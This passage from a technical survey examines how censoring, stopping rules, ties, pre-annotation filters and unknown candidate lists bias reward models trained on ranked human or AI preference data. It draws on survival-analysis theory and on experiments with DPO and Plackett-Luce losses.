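Saha and Gopalan's bound for winners has no such term because they measure errors in weights instead of utilities. Suppose the best response has weight 1 and two poor ones have weights 0.02 and 0.01. If ε is 0.05, the learner may rank the two poor ones in either order without penalty. Their rewards still differ by 0.69, as those of A and B do in the running example, so Alovisetti and colleagues would count reversing them as an error if ε were 0.5.

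The more suitable criterion depends on how the developer uses the reward model. If the reward model only has to choose the best of several samples, the order of the poor ones hardly matters. In reinforcement learning, the language model may still be producing mostly poor answers, and the reward model then has to rank them. Single choices are weak training data for this unless the choice sets group similar responses together.

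Alovisetti and colleagues leave open the cases between the two extremes, such as top-k data. The example with weights of 49 and 1 suggests that how much is lost depends on whether the recorded picks go far enough down the ranking to include the weak responses.

### Training language models on ranked choices

Tang and Feng tested several kinds of record on real language models. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 rather than human annotators, and cut the rankings down to each kind of record. They trained the language models directly, using the implicit reward from DPO, so the experiment didn't produce a reward model whose accuracy they could measure.

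The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts. Each score is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against answers from older versions of GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini judged the comparisons, except in the column for the second judge, GPT-5-mini.

| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge | Training hours |
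|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| All pairs from the top two, DPO | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | not reported | 11.5 |
| Top one of five, softmax | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 3.5 |
| Top two of five, softmax | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 3.5 |

With the first judge, the softmax losses beat DPO trained on the extreme pair by about 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3 on Arena-Hard. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared after length adjustment, which suggests much of it came from longer answers. With the second judge, the softmax losses scored slightly below DPO, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

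The comparison also changes more than the amount of preference information. Training on the extreme pair uses two responses per prompt, while the softmax losses use all five. Pairing the best response with the worst distorts the reward differences, as the earlier calculation with A and C showed.

Adding the second pick made almost no difference to the softmax results, although it should nearly double the information for five equally good responses, from 0.80 to 1.55. That calculation assumes a noisy annotator, not a fixed reward model. With 64,000 prompts, information per prompt may also no longer have limited performance.

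Training on all the pairs gave the worst results of the four and took the longest. Lost information can't explain the poor result, since at equal rewards the seven pairs from each prompt keep about 99% of the information in the top-two record. Training took almost eight times as long as with a single pair, which suggests that the program processed each pair separately. InstructGPT's first reward model overfitted when trained this way, and the same may have happened here. The result is therefore only weak evidence against training on all the pairs when the program keeps each prompt's pairs together and scores each response once.

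Tang and Feng also varied the number of recorded picks, but with a different loss. It comes from a Mallows model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the order of the responses and not on the size of the gaps between them. With five responses, the results were:

| Picks recorded | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
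| 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| 4 (full ranking) | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

Recording two or three picks worked best, but the differences are small. On Arena-Hard they are well within the confidence intervals of about ±2 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise. That is plausible for human annotators, but here the same reward model supplied every rank. Training time didn't depend on the number of picks.

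The choice of loss had a larger effect than the number of picks. A model trained with the Mallows loss on only the best and worst responses scored 48.7 on the unadjusted AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.2 for one trained with DPO on the same kind of data. With the second judge, the best-and-worst Mallows version scored 27.4 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the versions trained on one pick (25.4) and two picks (25.8). The experiments therefore don't show that recording more of the ranking improves the trained model.

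### Rankings from a vision-language model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) trained reward models and compared the Plackett-Luce loss with training on pairs taken from the same kind of ranking. The tasks were opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button with a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of the scene by progress towards the goal. The reward model learned from these full rankings and provided the reward for training the robot.

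Each training run included 182 rounds of feedback with four queries per round. The table shows the percentage of test attempts that succeeded at the end of training, averaged over five runs:

| Source of the reward | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
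| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Separate pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Simulator's own reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Plackett-Luce did better than pairs in three of the nine matched comparisons and worse in the other six. Its largest advantage was on the button task with five pictures. The p-value for that difference was 0.045 before Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons and 0.405 after. They still present the difference as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help.

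The information calculation predicts that the difference between Plackett-Luce and pairs would be hard to detect. For equally good items, pairs keep 96% of the information in a ranking of three and 92% in a ranking of five. Five runs per method are too few to detect so small an effect because results vary widely between runs. On the drawer task with one query per round and three pictures, the success rates of individual runs ranged from 0 to 85% for Plackett-Luce and from 0 to 100% for pairs.

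More surprisingly, rankings did no better overall than separate pairs. Each method made four comparisons per round, and a full ranking of five equal items contains more than five times as much information as one pair. The drawer task left little room for improvement, since the simulator's own reward did no better than the learned ones. But on the other two tasks, the simulator's reward did much better than any learned reward. One possible explanation is that the vision-language model made systematic errors, which more rankings from the same model would repeat instead of averaging out.

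Neither experiment used human labels, so they don't measure how much a reward model loses when human annotators record only their first choice. A developer with full human rankings could test this by training one reward model on the full rankings and another on the top choices alone, then comparing their accuracy on new human judgements. If the Plackett-Luce model held and the responses were similar in quality, it would take about 2.6 times as many best-of-four choices to match the full rankings. Fewer would be needed if annotators ranked the lower responses carelessly, and more if the test concentrated on responses that rarely win.

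## When annotators decide where to stop ranking

The losses described so far assume that where an annotator stops ranking gives no information about the unpicked responses. But some annotators choose how many responses to rank, skip comparisons they find difficult, or reject every response on the list. These choices may depend on the same preferences the reward model has to learn.

### The exact condition

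A developer can ignore the stop if the censoring is independent. *A martingale approach to continuous-time marginal structural models* (2009) states the condition for a clinical trial: a patient still under observation must have the same risk of the event at each moment as in a trial without censoring. For a ranking, this means that whenever an annotator goes on to make another pick,

P(next pick is i | picks so far, annotator continues) = w_i / (total weight of the remaining responses)

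The decision to stop can depend on the picks already made. An annotator who always stops after picking A still meets the condition, because the record contains everything the decision depended on. The condition fails if the decision depends on which of the remaining responses the annotator would have picked next.

*On the assumption of independent right censoring* (Overgaard and Hansen, 2019) compares eight formal versions of this assumption and shows that they reduce to two. The weaker one concerns only the people still under observation and is the minimum required for standard survival estimates. The stronger one also requires that people who leave the study have the same prospects as those who stay. Fitting a reward model requires only the weaker version, but using the fitted model to fill in the ranks that annotators left out requires the stronger one.

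### Stopping rules that do no harm

*History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (Aalen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) lists three standard censoring schemes, each with a counterpart in annotation.

In type II censoring, a study ends after a set number of events. An annotator who must name exactly k responses stops in the same way, whichever response is picked k-th.

In random censoring, observation ends at a random time that is independent of the event times. A time limit acts as random censoring if the number of picks an annotator completes depends only on things like reading speed or interruptions. The limit is no longer harmless if annotators slow down when the remaining responses are hard to separate, because it then cuts off close decisions more often than easy ones.

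In type I censoring, observation ends at a fixed time. An annotator produces this kind of censoring by listing, in order, every response above a fixed bar. In the noisy-utility version of the model, response i clears a bar of height c if r_i + ε_i > c, which is equivalent to its clock ringing before time exp(−c). A fixed bar is therefore a fixed cut-off time in the race.

A bar of 1.39 puts the cut-off at 0.25. With the usual weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, A clears the bar 63% of the time, B 39%, and C and D 22% each. In 14% of annotations, none of them does. The time of the first ring is independent of which clock rings, so whenever there is a first pick, it is A with probability 4/8. The same argument applies to every later pick, so the usual loss recovers the right reward differences.

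This works only if the developer keeps annotations of every length. Among annotations with exactly one pick, the odds of A over B are 2.65 instead of 2. After A is picked, the remaining responses have a total weight of only 4, so the annotator is less likely to pick a second one than if C had been picked first. If the developer trains only on the one-pick annotations, perhaps because they all have the same format, the reward model learns the wrong reward differences.

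The same effect complicates the obvious test for informative stopping, which is to compare the first choices of people who ranked few items with those of people who ranked many. In the example, A is the first choice in 59% of one-pick annotations but in 50% of all annotations with a pick, even though the censoring is independent. Marden notes that in the American Psychological Association election, the number of candidates people ranked was statistically related to their ranking. That relationship doesn't by itself show that the usual likelihood is wrong.

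### What the stop itself can add

So far the loss has ignored the stop. It can also treat stopping as a choice. Suppose that "none of the rest" is a fifth option with weight 1. In the race it is a fifth clock, which ends the annotation when it rings. The total weight is now 9, and after A has been picked it is 5, so the record "A, then stop" has probability

4/9 × 1/5 = 0.089

Leaving the fifth clock out of the loss would still give unbiased reward differences, because a first pick that isn't a stop is A with probability 4/8, as before. Including it changes the gradient:

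| Response | Stop ignored | Stop included |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.62 |
| C | +0.125 | +0.31 |
| D | +0.125 | +0.31 |

The rewards for B, C and D now fall about two and a half times as fast, because A was picked over them first and the stop option second. The gradients in the second column add up to 0.69 instead of zero, because the stop option's score is fixed at zero and can't rise to offset the net fall in the rewards. Adding 1 to all four rewards would leave the usual loss unchanged, but here it lowers the probability of the record from 0.089 to 0.040.

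The stop therefore ties the scores to a reference point, though whether they then measure absolute quality is a separate question. The stop provides no evidence about the order of B, C and D, because only their total weight enters the formula. The reference point also shifts if the annotators' idea of what is good enough changes.

### Bars that move

There is now good evidence that this idea shifts. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. The share also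 rose for the same voter over time, and the rise remained after controlling for the prompts and for changes to the website.

For the fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the average share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In the stop-option model, this corresponds roughly to a two-thirds increase in the weight of the stop option or, equivalently, an increase of 0.5 in its reward. A reward model trained on both years with a single stop weight would treat this change in the voters as a difference between responses.

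The comparisons themselves were much more stable. Between January and August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that a rising bar could change the stronger model's share, because the comparisons that drop out might be ordered differently from those that remain. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a rising bar leaves that share unchanged, for the same reason that a fixed bar is harmless. The Arena result matches this prediction, but it averages over many pairs and could hide changes that cancel out. The stronger model's share also fell during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

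A bar that differs between annotators is equally harmless if strictness is unrelated to taste, since each annotation is its own stratum with its own cut-off. If the two are related, it can bias the results. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a short answer to a long one four times in five, and the other half have the opposite preference, so that each answer wins half the time overall. If the people who like long answers are stricter and reject both answers in half of their comparisons, the short answer wins 45% of all comparisons and the long one 30%. The recorded odds are then 1.5 to 1 instead of even, because stopping is independent within each group but not in the pooled data.

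### Skipping comparisons that feel too close

Some stopping rules distort the differences even if all annotators have the same tastes. Suppose an annotator compares A and B and records a winner only if their noisy utilities differ by more than 1. The true reward difference is 0.69, so

P(A recorded as winner) = σ(0.69 − 1) = 0.424

P(B recorded as winner) = σ(−0.69 − 1) = 0.155

The annotator skips the other 42% of comparisons. The odds for A among the recorded comparisons are 0.424/0.155, or about 2.73, when they should be 2. The fitted reward difference is 1.00 instead of 0.69, and more data won't correct the error.

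The weaker response, B, tends to win narrowly, so the rule removes a larger share of its wins. Here the annotator skips 53% of the comparisons that B would have won and 36% of those that A would have won. With a fixed bar, the two percentages would be equal.

The distortion stretches small reward differences by about 46% but adds at most 1 to large ones, so it isn't a simple change of scale. The responses stay in the correct order.

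Developers sometimes apply a similar rule themselves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained on pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. If the labels reflect the gap the annotator felt, discarding similar pairs exaggerates the reward differences in the same way.

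Whether dropping ties introduces bias depends on how the ties arise. Rao and Kupper proposed the threshold rule in 1967. In Davidson's 1970 model, the probability of a tie is instead proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The odds of a win still equal the ratio of the weights, so a developer can discard the ties without biasing the results.

The votes on one pair can't show which model is right, because both models can fit them exactly. If A wins 42% of the comparisons, B wins 16%, and annotators skip the remaining 42%, the threshold model fits with a reward difference of 0.69 and Davidson's model fits with a difference of 1.00. A second pair helps only a little. With the same settings and the same odds between A and C, the threshold model predicts ties in 32% of comparisons of A and C, and Davidson's model predicts 35%. Detecting that gap would take roughly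 a thousand comparisons.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that ignoring ties can bias the measured strength of preferences even when the true distributions of prompts and responses are known. However, the result holds for a particular model of ties, and under Davidson's model the bias would disappear.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) studied three sets of real arena votes in which 30–40% of the outcomes were draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two language models had similar ratings. Rating systems that ignored draws predicted later outcomes 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the system.

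This is weaker evidence against the threshold model than it seems. The threshold model predicts more ties in close contests, but the ratings describe each language model's average performance, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. Two language models with very different ratings may both answer an easy question correctly, and the resulting tie is good evidence that those two responses deserve similar scores, even though it is poor evidence about how the language models compare overall.

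*RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to improve models that predict how an environment will change, compared dropping tied pairs with giving each side half a win. The choice had small effects, which went in different directions across three environments. The ties came from a program that declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. Annotators who skip close comparisons discard pairs with real differences, so this result doesn't show that their skips are harmless.

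### Rankings as coarse data

A single theory covers the rules above. Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, call data coarse when an observation gives a set of possible values instead of one. "A is best" is coarse because it is consistent with six rankings of the four responses.

An analysis can ignore how the data became coarse if two conditions hold. First, the data must be coarsened at random. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) defines this, roughly, to mean that what we observe may depend on the full data only through the part we observe. For "A is best", the annotator must be equally likely to stop after A under all six rankings. Second, the stopping process and the preferences must have distinct parameters.

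A fixed k meets both conditions. A fixed bar meets the condition on randomness because, once A has been picked, the waiting time until the next ring depends only on the total weight of B, C and D. It fails the condition on parameters because that total weight also affects how soon the annotator stops. Ignoring the stop under a fixed bar therefore loses some information but causes no bias. Skipping close comparisons fails the condition on randomness, as the 36% and 53% figures show.

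Medical data can also have informative censoring. *Ignorability and coarse data some biomedical examples* applies the theory of coarse data to the Stanford heart transplant study and reports significant evidence of it.

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, ask what a method can still learn if it ignores the coarsening. They assume that the coarsening is rank-dependent, meaning that it selects positions in the ranking without regard to which items occupy them. Top-k data are a special case. A process that removed one particular item unless it came last would violate the assumption and make even an excellent item look terrible.

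When a record contains a single pair, choosing its two positions in the ranking uniformly at random gives the right odds, but always choosing the top two distorts them, as it did for the winner-and-runner-up pairs. With three items of weight 14, 5 and 1, always choosing the top two lowers the odds of the best item beating the worst from 14 to about 3.2.

Even so, they prove that under the Plackett-Luce model, the better item of any pair wins more than half of their recorded comparisons for any rank-dependent choice of positions. Copeland's method, which ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority of comparisons, therefore recovers the right order with enough data. The experiments suggested that fitting a Bradley-Terry model does so too, but the paper does not prove this.

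The guarantee depends heavily on the Plackett-Luce model. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give a counterexample in which one item comes first in 80% of rankings and last in the other 20%. If the record contains only the second and third places, this item appears only when it is last, so it loses every recorded comparison.

A reward model also usually needs more than a correct order. During training, a language model may have to trade a small loss in reward on one prompt against a large gain on another, so the sizes of the differences matter.

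### Recording the reason

The cheapest remedy is to ask annotators why they stopped. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) observes that the classical literature on survival analysis typically doesn't distinguish between types of censoring event. In annotation the distinction matters, because each reason calls for a different loss:

| Reason for stopping | Treatment in the loss |
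|---|---|
| Reached the required number of picks | Censor the remaining responses |
| Ran out of time for an unrelated reason | Censor the remaining responses |
| None of the rest is good enough | Censor them, or add a stop option |
| The rest are too close to separate | Add a model of ties |

This needs only one extra click, but it relies on annotators knowing and reporting their reasons. To avoid this problem in arena votes, Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest requiring every voter to choose the better answer and then separately say whether it is acceptable. The choices provide the reward difference without selection bias, and the second question shows how good an answer must be for voters to accept it.

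They also suggest keeping some unchanged models as a reference. In a test on 18 models, they used pairs without a given model to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted that drift from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer who uses a stop option could estimate its weight each month in the same way.

### Modelling the stop or the tie

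If the data already exist, the developer can model the stop or the tie in the likelihood. *Reward Lightning* (2026) does this for ties in a reward model that scores generated videos. It reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward differences, while a version that accounts for ties keeps those differences near zero. It fixes the parameter that controls how common ties are at 5.0, and the size of the learned differences depends on that choice.

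Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models in DPO, on translation and summarisation. Ordinary DPO performed worse when they added near-ties to the training data and labelled the slightly better response as the winner. Performance didn't drop if they instead labelled those pairs as ties and used either of the two models. But they selected the near-ties with automatic scores, so the experiment can't show which model describes human annotators who decline to choose.

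### Weighting and randomising

Another approach is to give more weight to annotations that were likely to go missing. If an annotator had probability G of continuing to the next pick, that pick gets weight 1/G. In the example with short and long answers, the stricter group records a choice half the time, so each of its choices gets weight 2. The weighted totals are then equal, as they should be.

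*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) explains that these inverse-probability-of-censoring weights require censoring to be independent given the observed circumstances, and the model of censoring to be correct. The paper combines the weights with a prediction of the outcome, which makes the estimate more stable and protects against some other errors, but not against a wrong censoring model. The variance also grows as G shrinks. If annotators make a second pick only 5% of the time, each second pick gets a weight of 20, and a few careless ones can dominate the result.

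The weights can't correct for skipped close comparisons. The annotator recorded 64% of A's wins and 47% of B's, so the correct weights would be 1/0.64 and 1/0.47. But we can't calculate these percentages from the data, because a skipped comparison has no recorded winner.

Randomisation can supply the missing information. A developer can assign each annotation a required number of picks before the annotator sees the responses, so that the length is independent of the ranking. Or the developer can let annotators skip comparisons, require an answer for a random one in five of those skipped, and give each of these answers weight 5. Because the developer knows the exact chance of a follow-up, this weighting returns the odds of A over B to 2.

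The follow-ups also provide a direct test of whether skipping is harmless. If it were, A would win as often in the skipped comparisons as in the recorded ones. Under the threshold rule, A wins 73% of the recorded comparisons but only 58% of the skipped ones, and about 80 follow-up answers on this pair would usually be enough to detect the difference. But an annotator who resents the extra question and clicks at random would pull the 58% towards 50%, and the correction would then make the reward difference too small.

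## When the candidate list is filtered or unknown

When an annotator stops early, the unpicked responses are still on record, so they can stay in the partial likelihood's denominator. But sometimes the record doesn't show which responses were compared. A filter may have removed some before the annotator saw them, the log may have kept only the winner, or the annotator may have read only part of the list. The partial likelihood then has the wrong risk sets, and the fitted rewards can be wrong even if the annotator follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

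### Responses that arrive late

In survival analysis, the late entry described earlier is called left truncation or delayed entry. For example, a patient who joins a study in month 6 belongs only in later risk sets. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model* (Vazquez, Locke and Xie, 2024) adjusts the risk sets in this way for a study that enrolled people with Parkinson's disease after diagnosis but before any cognitive symptoms. In simulations from *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* (Sondhi, 2021), this adjustment gave unbiased hazard ratios after accounting for patients' recorded characteristics, while ignoring delayed entry caused severe bias.

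The counterpart in annotation is a response generated after the annotator has judged earlier ones. Suppose the annotator picks A from A, B, C and D, a new response E arrives, and the annotator then picks E from B, C, D and E. The likelihood is

w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D) × w_E / (w_B + w_C + w_D + w_E)

E belongs only in the second denominator. If it also appears in the first, training penalises it for losing to A in a comparison that never took place. For example, if A, B and E are equally good, and the annotator first chooses between A and B and then compares E with the one not chosen, putting E in both denominators would give it a fitted weight 0.46 times that of A or B. That is a reward difference of 0.78, when the correct difference is zero.

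The match with survival analysis is exact only if the annotator judges the remaining responses afresh. A patient who joins a study in month 6 has survived until then, but E was not compared with A and could be better. If the annotator's opinions carry over from the first pick, B's loss to A suggests that this annotator rates B low. In the example with three equally good responses, E would then beat the remaining response two thirds of the time instead of half.

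The likelihood for carried-over opinions depends on the second pick. If it is E, we know that A and E both beat B, C and D, but not which of the two ranks higher, so the record is an unordered best two of five. If it is B, then A also beats E, because A beat B and B beat E. The record is then an ordinary top two of five, with E in both denominators.

Responses can also arrive late for a reason that affects the result. Sondhi's example is cancer patients who have genetic tests because their disease is getting worse, which makes their entry time informative about survival. An annotator who requests another response because the first four were disappointing creates the same problem. To test for this, Sondhi suggests adding entry time to the Cox model. A developer could add a term for late arrival to the reward, although a significant effect might also mean that the later responses were better.

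Edited responses need particular care. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, says that annotators ranked several responses and also selected one that could be corrected or improved with little editing. If the edited version joins the comparison, it enters late and nearly duplicates its original, so the assumption of independent noise is doubtful.

### Filters that run before annotation

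Developers may use a safety filter or an older reward model to remove responses before annotation. The denominator should then contain only the responses the annotator saw. With the usual weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, if a filter removes A, the probability that the annotator picks B from the other three is 2/4.

The error is easy to make if the program reads its choice sets from a list of everything the language model generated. Suppose the filter removes A from a random half of the lists. A then wins a quarter of all annotations, B three eighths, and C and D three sixteenths each. If every denominator includes all four responses, the fitted weights for A, B, C and D are in the ratio 4:6:3:3, so A ranks below B even though A is twice as likely to win when both are shown.

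If the denominators are correct, a filter is harmless as long as it doesn't depend on the annotator's noise in that judgement. It may depend on the prompt, the text or even the true reward. A filter that always removes the best response leaves the odds between the others unchanged, as Luce's choice axiom requires. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* notes that the Mallows model generally lacks this property, so a developer using a Mallows loss needs to know whether the filter ran before or after the annotator formed a ranking.

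Even with a valid likelihood, the data provide no direct evidence about the kinds of response that the filter excludes. If a safety filter removes every answer with dangerous instructions, the reward model extrapolates its scores for such answers from other text. This matters if the language model produces such answers during reinforcement learning.

A filter can also make the remaining responses too similar. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a pipeline that scored responses with an existing reward model and kept the 20 with the narrowest range of scores. It then chose four dissimilar responses from those 20. Reducing differences in general quality suits a study of personal taste, but it would make the data poor for learning about general quality. If a filter cuts a feature's spread to a fifth, the feature's variance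 falls to a twenty-fifth, and estimating its effect with the same precision takes about 25 times as many annotations.

When the filter is an older reward model, the developer can still show annotators a small random share of the responses it filters out. The new model's scores for such responses are then based on real comparisons, and the likelihood needs no correction as long as each denominator covers exactly the responses the annotator was choosing among.

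### When the annotator makes the shortlist

The result is different if the annotator's own opinion acts as the filter. Suppose an annotator skims A, B, C and D, shortlists the two that seem best, and then ranks those two. If the same noisy utilities determine both steps, the probability that A and B are shortlisted is 0.417, and the probability that they are shortlisted with A ranked first is 0.250. Among shortlists of A and B, A therefore wins with probability 0.250/0.417 = 0.60, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary pair. A developer who keeps only the final order and uses the Bradley-Terry loss would learn a reward difference of 0.41 instead of 0.69. The difference shrinks because B is shortlisted only when the annotator rates it fairly highly, which excludes many of the cases in which A would have won easily.

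If W_U is the total weight of the responses left off the shortlist, the correct probability for the final order is

P(A over B, given that both are shortlisted) = (w_A + W_U) / (w_A + w_B + 2W_U)

Here the probability that A beats B is (4 + 2) / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.60. The selection has the same effect as adding W_U, the total weight of the other responses, to the weights of both A and B, so longer lists bring the probability closer to 0.5. With 18 other responses of weight 1 each, A wins only 52% of the time.

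If C and D are still on record, the ordinary top-two likelihood of 0.25 is better because it includes both the probability of the shortlist, 0.417, and the probability of its final order, 0.60. If C and D are lost, repeated comparisons of A and B can't separate the reward difference from the effect of the shortlist. A 60% win rate fits weights of 4 and 2 with W_U = 2, but it also fits weights of 3 and 2 with no selection.

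A similar problem in survival analysis is right truncation, where the data include only subjects whose event has already happened. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, use the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that sample whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days, so the observed times from symptoms to death are too short. One correction divides the probability of each observed time by the probability that the person would be in the sample, and the shortlist formula makes the same kind of correction.

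Knockout tournaments can also create this bias. In the personalisation study, GPT-4 labelled the four remaining responses in a knockout of three pairwise comparisons. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have weights (exponentiated rewards) of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and A meets B in the final after A beats C and B beats D. If the judge's opinions stay the same throughout, A wins 62.5% of such finals, not the 66.7% that the pairwise model predicts. The correct likelihood when A wins is then the probability that A is the best of all four times the probability that B beats D, or 4/8 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the judge makes each judgement independently, the ordinary pairwise loss is correct for all three comparisons.

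A simple remedy is to have a different annotator rank the shortlist. The first annotator's noise then doesn't affect the second annotator's choice, and if both annotators have the same underlying tastes, the final order can be treated as an ordinary preference pair.

Filtering on the label itself causes a larger distortion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that keeps a pair if its label agrees with two reward models and flips the label if it doesn't. In tests of two earlier reward models as filters, people agreed with 69% and 72% of the kept labels, and with 57% and 61% of the flipped ones. Flipping may correct mistakes, but it also removes disagreement. If the filter makes every pair of A and C favour A, the labels are like those of the perfect judge described earlier and no longer determine how large the reward difference should be.

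### When the log keeps only the winner

Economists call the options a person considers the consideration set, and they often have to estimate preferences without observing it. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) notes that if the set contains only one option, the choice reveals nothing about preference. Assumptions about the set can also change the estimates substantially. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share each brand would have if buyers considered every brand. In one market, a brand's estimated share was 17% with the choice sets treated as known and 50% with them treated as unobserved.

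For a preference log that contains only the winning response, a tempting fix is to generate a new response and use it as the loser. Pukdee and colleagues analysed such pairs for a judge who makes no mistakes. With a noisy annotator, the result depends on the length of the original list. Suppose the language model produces A, B, C and D equally often, and the annotator picks from N independent samples, which may include repeats. These are the odds that the Bradley-Terry loss would learn for A over C:

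| Samples in the original list | Odds of A over C (true value 4) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 |
| Very many | 4.0 |

With one sample, the winner is whatever the language model produced. With two, C often wins because its only rival was D or another copy of C, and the new pair then wrongly has C beating A. In a very long list, every winner faces nearly the same mix of rivals, so the bias disappears.

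The correct likelihood averages over the lists the annotator might have seen. If the developer still has the language model and its settings, they can generate many sets of N − 1 rivals, calculate the winner's softmax probability against each set, and average these probabilities before taking the logarithm. With N = 2, a recorded win for A has an average probability of (1/2 + 2/3 + 4/5 + 4/5)/4 = 0.69. Any filter applied to the original lists must also apply to the simulated ones. *Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets* (2023) takes a related approach, estimating a distribution over the unseen sets and simulating them during fitting.

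Another option is to build the missing set from a person's past choices. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) proves that this can recover the right parameters if the person's choice probabilities stay the same across occasions. The method suits records of repeated shopping or travel better than preference data, where an annotator usually judges a prompt once.

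If the log has lost only some of the unchosen responses, the remaining ones can still form a valid denominator. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"* (2022) explains that an arbitrary subset isn't enough, because the correction depends on how the subset was chosen. The simplest safe case is the fair random draw described earlier for pairs. If a system deletes low-scoring losers to save space, the missing responses are not a random sample, and the likelihood needs a correction for the deletion rule.

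### Responses that nobody read

Even a complete list of displayed responses can include some that the annotator didn't read. Suppose the interface shows A, B, C and D in random order, and the annotator reads the first two and picks the better one. The denominator should contain only those two. If it contains all four, the fitted odds of A over C are 2.2 instead of 4. If the order is fixed and A always comes third, A never wins, and its fitted reward keeps falling.

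The most dangerous order for a candidate list is one based on an older reward model. The Seed1.5-VL report says reward models ranked the responses in advance to guide annotators. If annotators read only the top of such a list, the new reward model learns the old one's ranking as if people had confirmed it.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts with two responses each and tracked the mouse movements that 300 people used to reveal it. Annotators often decided before finishing the responses. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. A partly read response still belongs in the denominator, because the annotator considered and rejected it. But the reward model scores the full text, including an ending that may not have influenced the choice.

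The same study found no preference for the first or second response, and *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found no significant position preference among its human annotators. The mouse-tracking study covered only pairs of fairly short responses, so it doesn't show whether people read all of a nine-response list.

Reading time can help identify unread responses. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted votes on pairs of chatbot answers only if the voter had time to read both. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed this and other checks. A minimum reading time may also remove valid votes, because a voter can reject a garbled answer within seconds. For longer lists, an interface that reveals one response at a time can record which ones the annotator opened.

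If annotators read only until they find an acceptable response, an accurate record of what they read isn't enough. With the fixed bar from the discussion of stopping rules, A is acceptable 63% of the time and C 22%. If annotators read A and C in random order and choose the first that clears the bar, the odds of A over C are 6.0 instead of 4 among annotations where they read both. The correct likelihood multiplies the probabilities that each earlier response missed the bar by the probability that the chosen one cleared it.

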